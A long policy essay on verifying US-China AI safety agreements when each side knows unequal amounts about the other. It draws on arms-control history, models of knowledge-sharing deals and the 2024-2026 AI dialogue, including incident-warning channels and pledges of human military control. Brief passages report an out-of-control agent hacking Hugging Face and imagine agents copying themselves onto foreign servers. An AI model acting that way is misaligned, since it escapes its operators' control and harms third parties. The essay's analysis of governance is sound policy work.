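Monitoring that needs the rival's consent runs into another problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arming is expensive for both sides, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no agreement.

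One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to places that Saddam Hussein's security services used, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Iraq was partly justified in suspecting the inspectors, though it was also hiding things from them.

The same trade-off affects talks about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who defends talks with China as a way to "get visibility into where China is going". She adds that without talks, the United States couldn't understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chu was addressing Americans, but a Chinese official who read this would have good reason to reveal less.

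*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere. A government that expected sabotage would try to hide its projects, which would make them harder to monitor for any other purpose.

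Unequal knowledge makes the trade-off harder. Suppose that A already sees a share *a* of what full openness would reveal about B, and B already sees a share *b* of what it would reveal about A. Seeing everything is worth *v* to each side, and being fully seen costs each side *c*. Mutual openness then changes their payoffs by:

- for A: *v*(1 − *a*) − *c*(1 − *b*)
- for B: *v*(1 − *b*) − *c*(1 − *a*)

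This example uses invented numbers in a simple model that extends Coe and Vaynman's argument, with *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. If each side already sees 45% of the other, both gain 0.275. If A sees 70% of B and B sees only 20% of A, A loses 0.1 and B gains 0.65. The total gain is still 0.55, but A refuses because it would learn little and reveal a lot.

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers, published maps and congressional hearings, whereas Americans knew little about Soviet bases. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. According to his son Sergei, he feared that the Americans would discover how weak the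 Soviet Union was and be tempted to attack sooner.

The refusal fits the model but doesn't prove it. Khrushchev might have refused just to protect his bases from bombing, even if he had known little about American forces. Eisenhower said later that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse, so the proposal may have been partly propaganda.

A later case reversed the positions. By the time the United States and Russia signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, American satellites were much better than Russian ones, so the treaty's observation flights gave the United States less new information than they gave Russia. American critics of the treaty made this argument, and the United States left in November 2020. Its official reason was that Russia had restricted some flights, so this case also has more than one explanation. Still, in both 1955 and 2020, the country that rejected openness could already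 see more than its rival.

Which country can see more of the other's AI work depends on the subject. The United States can already run most Chinese models, so it would gain less than China from mutual access to unreleased ones. China can already read a great deal about American data centres, so it would gain less than the United States from mutual openness about buildings and chips. If the theoretical model is right, each government will resist openness on the subject where the other wants it. Trading access to American models for information about Chinese data centres might then suit both better than equal terms on either subject.

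### What outsiders could check in an AI agreement

Satellites helped arms control because countries could use them to monitor rivals without permission. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted monitoring by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with it. The agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles. A limit on data centres could similarly lead rivals to compete more on algorithms, which outsiders can't see.

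*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Five need little or no help from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two rely on chips that would report their own location or activity.

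Newer methods are designed to prove compliance without exposing secrets. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later check a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show a training record that matched the fingerprints. The check could run on computers that both sides trusted, so inspectors wouldn't need to take the model away. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still needs development, and all of it needs the monitored country's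 cooperation.

Without that cooperation, the evidence so far suggests the following:

| Commitment | What outsiders can observe | How well they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centre above a certain size | Land, buildings, cooling and power | Well for very large sites, poorly for many small ones |
| Keep a site's computing capacity under a cap | An estimate of capacity | Only large breaches |
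| Pause the training of advanced models | Almost nothing, because the same chips can serve customers | Poorly |
| Release models only with agreed safeguards | How the released model behaves | Well for open-weight models, less well for closed ones |
| Publish safety tests before release | Whether the company published them | Well for publication, poorly for honesty |
| Report serious incidents | Harm that reaches people outside the company | Poorly for incidents inside a laboratory |

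The bottom of the Horinger estimate's 90% interval is 44% of its central figure. With the same uncertainty, an outsider could not confidently accuse a country of breaching a cap until the central estimate was about 2.25 times the cap. A country could therefore run roughly twice the agreed capacity without much fear of a solid accusation. Sharper pictures would help only a little if analysts still had to guess which chips were inside, whereas an inspector could count them.

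Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to test, but CAISI points out that anyone who runs such a model can bypass them. A country could therefore keep this commitment and still leave the model open to misuse.

Barnett and Scher think governments can probably see a good deal of one another's AI projects today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change. A few hundred chips would fit in an ordinary office building, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with that few, satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

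## Scientific exchange between rivals

Scientists who meet, visit each other's laboratories or write papers together can ask each other what they were trying to achieve, which analysts can't do from satellite pictures or tests of a released model. Unlike open-source monitoring, scientific exchange needs the rival's consent, and both sides learn from it.

Some of what scientists learn from each other never appears in a paper. In the late 1970s, Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow measured how long vibrations last in a sapphire crystal, which matters for detecting gravitational waves. Western laboratories failed to reproduce the result for about twenty years. The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed a group in Glasgow as it tried, reported in 2001 that the group succeeded after Russian colleagues came to work beside it. The Russians hung the crystal from a fine thread, which they greased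 very lightly, sometimes with grease from their own skin. Their published papers had said little about such details. The visit also gave the Glasgow scientists a reason to trust Russian measurements that some in the West had begun to doubt. AI research also depends on unwritten skill, such as the engineering behind OpenAI's training on human feedback.

Conversation can also show whether a rival understands a danger the way one does oneself. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, American officials urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, because each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. The Americans could not have learned that he rejected their reasoning by counting Soviet missiles. Soviet and American scientists had been discussing the problem at private meetings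 for several years, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed to the treaty.

Working together can also produce methods that both sides trust, which can make it possible to verify a later agreement.

### Locks for a rival's bombs

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines when nuclear powers share safety and security technology with rivals. One of the main technologies it covers is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer,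 described American precautions in a public speech that he expected Moscow to notice.

Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding's study, report that the United States shared basic designs for the locks. This was possible because both sides could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

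Later locks were harder to share because designers built them deep into the warhead, so that tampering would disable the weapon. Explaining such a lock meant explaining part of the warhead. When Chinese weapons scientists sought help with locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration declined, reportedly for fear of revealing too much about American designs. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began exchanging visits that decade, but the contacts collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead secrets.

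The United States went further with Russia. The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in 1992, and their scientists later worked together on guarding nuclear material and on warhead safety. Ding attributes the difference partly to the technology. Enemies can share a simple device just by describing the idea, but a complicated one requires unwritten knowledge, which scientists pass on only after building trust by working together.

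Pakistan, more a wary partner than a rival, shows that the receiving side can refuse too. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, including on fences, detectors and training. It did not supply its own locks. American lawyers worried about breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officers feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

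These are few cases, and most of the evidence comes from the American side. By analogy, an AI laboratory could explain to a rival in an afternoon why it keeps an emergency stop outside the model's control. Sharing a monitor built into its own unreleased model would be much harder, because the rival could make little use of the monitor without knowing the model.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each could detect the other's tests from abroad, because an explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. The hard part was working out the size of the explosion. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

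magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + correction for the rock

American scientists had fitted *A* and *B* to explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries waves better, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test of the same size. An American test in Alaska in 1965 had shown how large the error could be, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

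The Soviet Union knew the yields of its own tests, but the Americans had to guess the correction needed to estimate them. In 1977 an Air Force panel accepted that a correction was necessary, but chose a value about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the yield limit. With the best estimate of the correction, the estimated yields of all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit.

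The obvious remedy was to record explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data after ratification, but the US Senate had not ratified it. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, in Russia. The Soviet Union accepted, but the United States then withdrew the offer because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

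Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification, according to the National Security Archive. That October the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site. Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already calling for monitoring stations at both countries' sites. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986, and Americans installed the first instruments in Kazakhstan in early July. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) described the installation as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

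The Soviet leadership also wanted publicity. *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), dated 9 July, backed the scientists' agreement and offered government help. It also told the Central Committee's propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The project therefore served Soviet propaganda, but the instruments could still give accurate readings.

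NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans for three seismic stations in each country, at a first-year cost of $2.4 million. The permanent stations in the Soviet Union would have instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, able to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site. The American government did not make the exchange equal. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test range only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a measuring method the Reagan administration preferred. The Soviet side did not accept.

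In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site. The stations clearly recorded one of them, a charge of only 10 tons, from 255 kilometres away. Because the scientists knew the size of each charge, they could measure how well the rock carried the waves. But the Soviet authorities had the instruments switched off during their own nuclear tests, so the project did not monitor any weapons.

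Stations inside a country can also record kinds of waves that are often too weak to measure from abroad. With one kind of wave, the usual uncertainty was a factor of two, which means that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If several methods each have an uncertainty factor *K* and their errors are independent, combining *Z* of them gives a factor of:

*K*^(1/√*Z*)

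Combining two methods reduces an uncertainty factor of 2 to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5, which narrows the range for the same test to roughly 100 to 225 kilotons. Combining methods reduces only random error. An error in the correction for the rock has to be fixed separately, which is why explosions of known size were valuable.

### What the stations did for the test-ban talks

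The first effects were in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted on 8 August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC thought its project had brought about the vote by persuading key moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing, but it had an interest in claiming credit. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

The administration moved more slowly. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, even though one of its complaints about seismologists was that they had no hard data from Soviet territory. That September, the two governments announced that they would begin full-scale negotiations by 1 December on ending nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since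 Moratorium*.

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. At the Nevada explosion, the method favoured by the Reagan administration put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit set by the 1974 treaty. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140 kilotons. The State Department said that the test complied with the treaty. Both readings were within the methods' margins of error, but the episode weakened the argument that seismology was the unreliable method. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, with new verification procedures.

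Historians and participants disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian account of the project, argue that it got the stalled talks moving. van der Vink and Paine think that verification was never the main obstacle during the decade, and that officials who wanted to keep testing used exaggerated doubts about it to delay a ban. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was not a neutral observer, but a former Pentagon official said much the same in 1988 about CORRTEX, a method that needs a hole drilled beside a known test and so can't detect a secret one. He wrote that opponents of a ban saw its limitations as virtues, because working on it took time away from a complete ban.

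Both accounts can be true if the exchange removed an argument but could not change what the opponents wanted. The exchange also led to lasting seismic monitoring. In April 1988, a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network, with about 20 stations planned on Soviet territory. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1996) described seismic stations that scientists ran in Central Asia as a useful addition to the official system for monitoring a complete test ban. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

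### Which AI safety research rivals could share

AI has no exact counterpart to a seismometer, which records an explosion without helping anyone build a bomb. Research on making AI safer often makes it more useful too. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and better products.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore asked, for each of four areas of technical safety research, whether working with a rival could do any of the following:

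- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere
- help the rival catch up
- expose sensitive information
- give a hostile partner an opening to cause harm

| Area | An example of joint work | Main danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for proving how much computing power a training run used | Revealing details of hardware, or letting a partner plant a flaw that helps it fake compliance | Easier |
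| Protocols | Standards for reporting incidents or protecting model weights | A government bends the standard to suit its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Tampering, or using the cluster to build harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Better tests of what models can do | Sharing techniques that also make a model more capable | Harder |

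They rate protocols as easier to cooperate on because writing down what both sides already know reveals little. They also rate verification research favorably because a method can often confirm a claim without revealing anything new. To guard against planted flaws, they propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Such openness might have eased Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch, but the lock was secret.

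Evaluations are difficult for rivals to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and some developers then put the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous skill also lets a hostile developer measure progress towards it. However, the danger varies a great deal within each area. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less than tests of skill at cyberattacks, and sharing testing software is safer than sharing a computing cluster.

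Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning about the technology rather than measurements of past collaborations, and they did not weigh the benefits of each area. Two of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so they may be more sympathetic to exchange than most security officials.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases this idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

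In their model, a leader and a laggard each decide in every period whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with some probability, and each discovery has a small chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then earns a benefit in every later period and the loser suffers a loss. Research can also cause accidents, which hurt both sides.

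Ordinary discoveries produce value each period. Each side gets half the value of any discovery they both have, and the leader keeps the full value of any that it alone has. If each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, a leader with 12 discoveries facing a laggard with 10 earns 10 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.3, and the laggard earns 4.5.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap never changes. After the next discovery the totals are 13 and 11, and both sides earn 0.45 more per period. The laggard saves the cost of research, and the world has fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. If the leader withheld the older discovery, it would earn another 0.45 per period, but it keeps to the deal because the laggard would start racing again.

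The deal works only if the gap is the right size. Stafford and Trager give an example with ordinary discoveries worth 0.9, a 40% chance of a discovery in each period and a 10% chance that any discovery ends the race. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The results depend on how many discoveries the laggard is behind:

- At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win.
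- At a gap of two, both sides prefer the deal.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because the laggard no longer threatens it much.

If losing costs 1 instead of 4, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

Paying a laggard not to race can fail in cases where sharing knowledge with it would work. The laggard falls further behind while it isn't researching, and once it is too far behind to race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the money. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which avoids the commitment problem that the leader's growing strength would otherwise cause.

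Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can hide what it does. If the laggard can research in secret, the deal can still hold when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and severe, because the laggard would rather be given discoveries than research them itself. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. This deal is more fragile, since an unlucky leader may have nothing new to hand over and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

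In the basic model, each side knows the size of the gap. If instead the true gap is three and the laggard knows it, but the leader thinks it is two, both would accept the deal, and it would end if the leader learned the truth. Similarly, an American government that overrated Chinese AI might be more willing to share, although it would also be more frightened.

One historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union first drafted as a plain ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is not the only reason, because many countries relied on an ally's weapons for protection. The historian Dane Swango denies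 that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them found that joining the treaty makes this less likely.

The nuclear bargain is much easier to imagine than an AI one. A civilian reactor is useful to a country that never builds a bomb, but nobody has drawn a clear line between ordinary and transformative AI. An AI bargain also requires the laggard to let its rival develop transformative AI first. A Chinese government that fears what the United States would do with that power would be accepting the outcome it fears, and the model leaves out how the winner will behave afterwards.

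### Exchange in 2025 and 2026

American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data in Bucknall and colleagues' paper. Most American safety papers have no foreign author.

Bedoor AlShebli, Shahan Ali Memon and colleagues (2024) studied about five million AI papers and matched joint papers by American and Chinese scientists with similar papers from each country alone. Joint papers had always had more impact, though they were still relatively rare. Matching can't fully rule out that the strongest scientists are more likely to find partners abroad, which could explain some of the difference.

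The United States and China narrowed their science agreement when they renewed it in December 2024, limiting it to basic research and leaving out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. Visas are another obstacle to scientific exchange. The AI conference NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City to its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly for researchers who couldn't easily enter the United States.

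In March 2026 NeurIPS published new submission rules that seemed to bar researchers from any institution on a wide range of American sanctions lists, including large Chinese technology companies. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers narrowed the rule within days and said they had made a mistake. The dispute shows that a legal compliance clause can quickly threaten a channel that thousands of scientists use, even if nobody intended it to.

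Smaller dialogues have continued. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who works in Beijing. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. Participants can question each other, so their joint statements are better evidence of shared understanding than separate speeches. But they speak only for themselves, and the organisers invite people who already take the risks seriously.

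Chinese experts have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. Its interim version in May 2024 involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. The American government declined to back the second full edition, published in February 2026. Scientists could still contribute, but Chinese readers could no longer assume that Washington accepted the text.

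### Who gains when one side knows more

Critics of exchange say that the better-informed side just takes the other's work. Jeffrey Stoff, who co-wrote a study of American government-funded research with Chinese defence laboratories, told ISDP (2026) that "China has been exploiting European S&T and innovation for decades". On this view, Chinese scientists already read everything the West publishes, and visits let them learn what it doesn't publish.

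The objection is strongest where unwritten skill is valuable and the partner has military ties. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, trained many people who went on to lead Chinese AI companies. But other countries also benefited from the lab. In 2015 a team there, led by Kaiming He, published a method for training much deeper neural networks, which researchers around the world then used.

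The objection is weaker for published safety research. A side that already reads nearly everything its rival publishes gains little from one more joint paper, while the side that reads less has more to learn. Americans who work with Chinese scientists find out which Chinese results to trust and which public statements colleagues take seriously, which is hard to learn from translations.

Exchange can also help the better-informed side by making its claims easier to believe. In the dispute over nuclear tests, Soviet officials knew that their tests were smaller than the Americans claimed, but their statements had little credibility. They wanted the Americans to know more, so they let foreign scientists measure the ground. The Americans, who had started with worse information, got the data.

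The leader can also benefit from sharing a safety method even if the rival offers nothing in return. Suppose the method cuts the chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster from 5% to 3%, and that coming second is 0.9 times as bad for the leader as the disaster. The leader then gains as long as the method raises the rival's chance of winning by less than 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the gain shrinks if the rival deploys earlier because it feels safer. Many safety standards would raise the rival's chance of winning by much less than that, but a technique that makes training much cheaper would probably raise it by more.

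Closing the exchange would also leave much of the imbalance in place, because Chinese researchers could still read American papers. Sending more American researchers to Chinese laboratories would reduce the imbalance, because they could learn things there that newsletters and satellite pictures don't contain.

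## Which AI safety agreements can work when knowledge is unequal

Scientists can help prepare an agreement, but only governments can commit armies and regulators to it. American and Chinese officials have discussed sharing test methods, warning each other of incidents and keeping humans in control of military decisions. Verified limits on AI development remain a proposal from researchers. These measures differ in what each side must know about the other and in whether anyone would notice cheating.

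### What the governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the pledge in their written accounts of the meeting.

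The United States and China agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 (Sheehan, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Relations were not warm. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned the competition over technology (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

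The US-China dialogue on AI took shape in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and that they did not discuss chip export controls. An official at China's Ministry of Commerce later said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue, which had already held its first meeting and would hold another by the end of November. The two sides also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, though the Chinese statement gave little detail, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

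Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which doesn't explain what the guardrails are. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

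It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months"). Five days after the Shenzhen summit, a Caixin photo caption still described the session as due in November, and no public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have postponed it, or counted the leaders' conversation about AI as the session.

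### Sharing test methods

According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees such exchanges as one of the most valuable things the dialogue could produce. They are part of an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two share what they learn about threats and how to detect them.

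To share tests safely, each side has to judge how much a test would help the other build the ability it measures. Sheehan accepts that safe and risky sharing are sometimes hard to tell apart. His rule of thumb is that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can yet measure safety in percentages like these, so officials would be comparing rough guesses. Where the details look too risky to share, Sheehan would have them discuss general approaches to testing.

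As with other exchanges, the Americans probably have more to learn, because they read less of the other side's work. Sheehan points out that China has spent four years building a system in which companies must register and test their models, and in which experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. He thinks Americans could learn from how this system works, as Chinese policymakers already learn from American ideas, but he doesn't want them to copy it, because much of it serves censorship and state control over companies.

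Rivals can exchange testing methods with little risk of cheating. A government could hand over a useless test, but the other side would soon notice when it tried the test on its own models. Lying becomes a problem once the two sides start comparing results. The United States has the advantage here because its testers can download most Chinese models and repeat the test. Suppose a Chinese company reports that its model refused 95% of 200 dangerous requests, and American testers get 80% with the same method. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. If the testers get 92%, luck would produce a gap that large more than one time in five, so they couldn't catch a small exaggeration. Chinese testers couldn't repeat an American company's test on an unreleased model at all.

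Agreed results would matter more if a government had promised to act on them. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin in November, proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn an exchange of information into an obligation, and the two sides' unequal ability to check each other would become a real obstacle. American officials could point to a Chinese model that had failed an agreed test, while Chinese officials would often have to take an American company's word.

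### Warning each other of incidents

An incident channel works only if both sides know what belongs in it. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the American proposal as covering AI incidents "that could threaten national security". According to 信報, Bessent's examples were out-of-control AI agents and non-state attackers. He also cited a recent case in which an out-of-control OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, and said OpenAI's management was responsible. Nobody has said whether a similar attack on a Western company would call for a warning to Beijing.

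Chinese negotiators apparently see the same gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss") comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It reports that the September talks were too short to settle details, and lists what remained for November:

- a shared definition of "major risk" and of which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control
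- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information
- what happens to a side that fails to report

EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of mid-November, public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Staffing matters, as it did in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis.

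Nuclear accidents offer a precedent for the reporting rule. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires them to promptly report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Soviet Union signed it at once, since concealment had already failed and it had little to lose by promising openness.

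Unlike a nuclear accident, an AI incident doesn't release radiation that other countries can detect. A runaway agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves traces there, but they may not show who built it or whether the attack was deliberate. The owner can say it was an accident, but so can a government that ordered the attack, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much more believable, because a spy who sent one would lose access to the target. Technical details that the victim can check against its own records, such as the addresses the agent used, make the warning more believable still.

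Many incidents would never leave the laboratory, and unequal knowledge matters a great deal for these. Suppose that admitting an incident causes a government 1 unit of embarrassment, and being caught hiding one causes 4. A government will then report an incident only if it thinks the other side has more than a one-in-four chance of finding out. American newspapers, courts and companies disclose a lot, so suppose also that Beijing would learn of 60% of the incidents Washington tried to hide, while Washington would learn of only 15% of those Beijing hid. The expected embarrassment from hiding is then 2.4 for the United States, which reports, and 0.6 for China, which doesn't. China would learn about American incidents from both the news and the reporting channel, and the United States would hear nothing through the channel.

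The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why equal rules could have unequal effects and why silence would be hard to interpret. If China reported nothing for a year, American officials couldn't tell whether it had been safe or had withheld reports. They would probably assume the worst and stop reporting too.

In this example, China would report an incident if the penalty for hiding it rose above 6.7 or the harm from admitting it fell below 0.6. A higher penalty corresponds to the last item on Yuyuan Tantian's list, which is striking because the account is so close to the state broadcaster. Neither government has named a penalty, however. The harm from admitting an incident could fall if, for instance, the two sides kept warnings confidential and promised not to exploit them politically. Confidentiality would also reduce the danger that a warning speeds up a rival's research. It would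 be easier to arrange than penalties, since no court or agency could impose a penalty on either country.

Agreements to warn other governments are easiest to sustain for incidents that cross borders. If a company loses control of an AI agent that is copying itself onto foreign servers, its government needs foreign help to stop the agent. That gives the government a selfish reason to warn others, so a warning channel could work for such cases even between governments that hide everything else.

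### A pledge of human control

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in several ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account of the talks, AI should stay "always under human control", which could mean any of these.

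Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work in practice. To know what the other has promised, each side would need at least definitions of a major action and of the person's role in it. That role is hard to define. If three officers had to approve a swarm's attacks on 200 targets within a minute, they would have 180 seconds of attention between them, or 0.9 seconds per target. A human would be involved in every decision, but nobody could weigh one in that time.

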